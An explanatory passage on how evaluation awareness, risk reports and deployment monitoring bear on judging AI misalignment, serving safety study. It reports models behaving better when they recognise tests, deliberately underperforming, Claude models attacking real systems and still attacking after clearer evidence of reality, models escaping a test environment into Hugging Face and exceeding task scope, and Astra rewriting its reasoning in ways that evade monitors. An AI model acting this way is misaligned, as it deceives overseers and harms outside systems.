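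Newer models recognise tests more often. The AI newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though it puts less of its reasoning into words. Apollo concluded that this greatly weakened its tests of Astra. Astra's successor showed still more signs of recognising tests, according to OpenAI safety documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

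A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the tests it recognises and in 5% of the situations it takes to be real. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured failure rate is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%.

If a model's successor recognises 99% of tests but is otherwise the same, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls to about 0.15%. That is roughly a seventh of the earlier model's measured rate, even though both models misbehave 5% of the time in use.

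A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so testers can't rely on setting aside the transcripts in which it mentions one. Anthropic therefore looks for signs of recognition in the model's internal activations. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company then suppresses those signals to see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the behaviour gets worse, the original test overestimated how well the model behaves. If it doesn't, that is reassuring only to the extent that the researchers found and suppressed the right signals.

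Models also mistake real situations for tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. In one transcript, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make this evidence plainer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked, so a mistaken belief that it was being tested doesn't fully explain the attack.

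Anthropic found these incidents by searching transcripts rather than sampling them. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If each incident corresponds to one transcript, a random sample of 3,000 from the 481 million would have had about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including any of them.

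### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers still have to decide whether a model is safe enough to use. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) attributes the change to the security incidents, while Anthropic describes it as a response to increased uncertainty.

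Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons for rating the risk "low". Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models are good at causing harm covertly. It expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, and thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. For unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. It argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining harm. It lists as limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

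METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

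It may seem odd to accept a conclusion while doubting the methods behind it, but the two judgements are consistent. Suppose a reviewer begins with a 5% belief that the risk is high, and that the developer's methods always report "low" when the risk really is low. If the methods would also report "low" in 90% of cases where the risk is high, then a report of "low" reduces the reviewer's 5% only to about 4.5%. If they would miss a high risk only 10% of the time, the same report reduces it to about 0.5%. A reviewer with the weaker methods can still believe that the risk is probably low, but nearly all of that belief comes from what the reviewer knew beforehand. (These numbers are invented, and METR did not publish any such calculation.)

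Limited capability is a good reason for that prior belief, because if a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, no trigger will make it succeed. But the evidence of limited capability also comes from tests. Redwood Research considers the existing tests of covert capabilities weak, because models probably recognise them, testers may not draw out everything the models can do, and a model could deliberately underperform without anyone noticing. Astra's results on safety research show that a model can underperform in ways that monitors mostly miss, even without a plan to deceive.

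Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but they say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

### Realistic tests and monitoring in use

Some developers have responded by making tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks contain fewer of the artificial details that reveal a test, and they come from a distribution that the model will face in use. But a simulation can differ from real use in ways that a model can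 detect, and tasks from OpenAI's staff may not include the requests that outsiders send.

Tests of Astra in more artificial settings gave conflicting results. OpenAI built one after some of its earlier models had escaped a test environment and broken into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In that test, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards did so 48% of the time. Astra did worse than Sol when the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models stay within the scope of a security task, completing a simulated attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra's rate fell substantially when the institute stated explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds.

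Both results may be correct for the tests that produced them. A developer who saw only the first would have concluded that Astra was much safer than Sol, and one who saw only the second would have concluded the opposite.

The other main response is to monitor the model after release. OpenAI monitors the full sequence of Astra's actions in every external session where it uses tools. This removes the gap between test and deployment because the monitor covers real use, including any session in which someone uses a secret trigger. The monitor doesn't have to detect the trigger if it can detect the harmful action that follows.

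A monitor has to recognise the action it is meant to catch, and some monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning. When OpenAI instructed models to modify reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, but adds that the evidence comes largely from tests that told the model to do so, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall. It concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

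Monitoring also detects a failure only once it has begun. If a monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and misses the rest at random, it will almost certainly catch someone who uses a trigger ten times, but it has a 10% chance of missing the first use. Early detection may be enough when the developer can undo the harm. If the harm is irreversible, a case Anthropic's *Risk Report* treats separately, the monitor has to stop the action before it takes effect and may have only one chance to do so.
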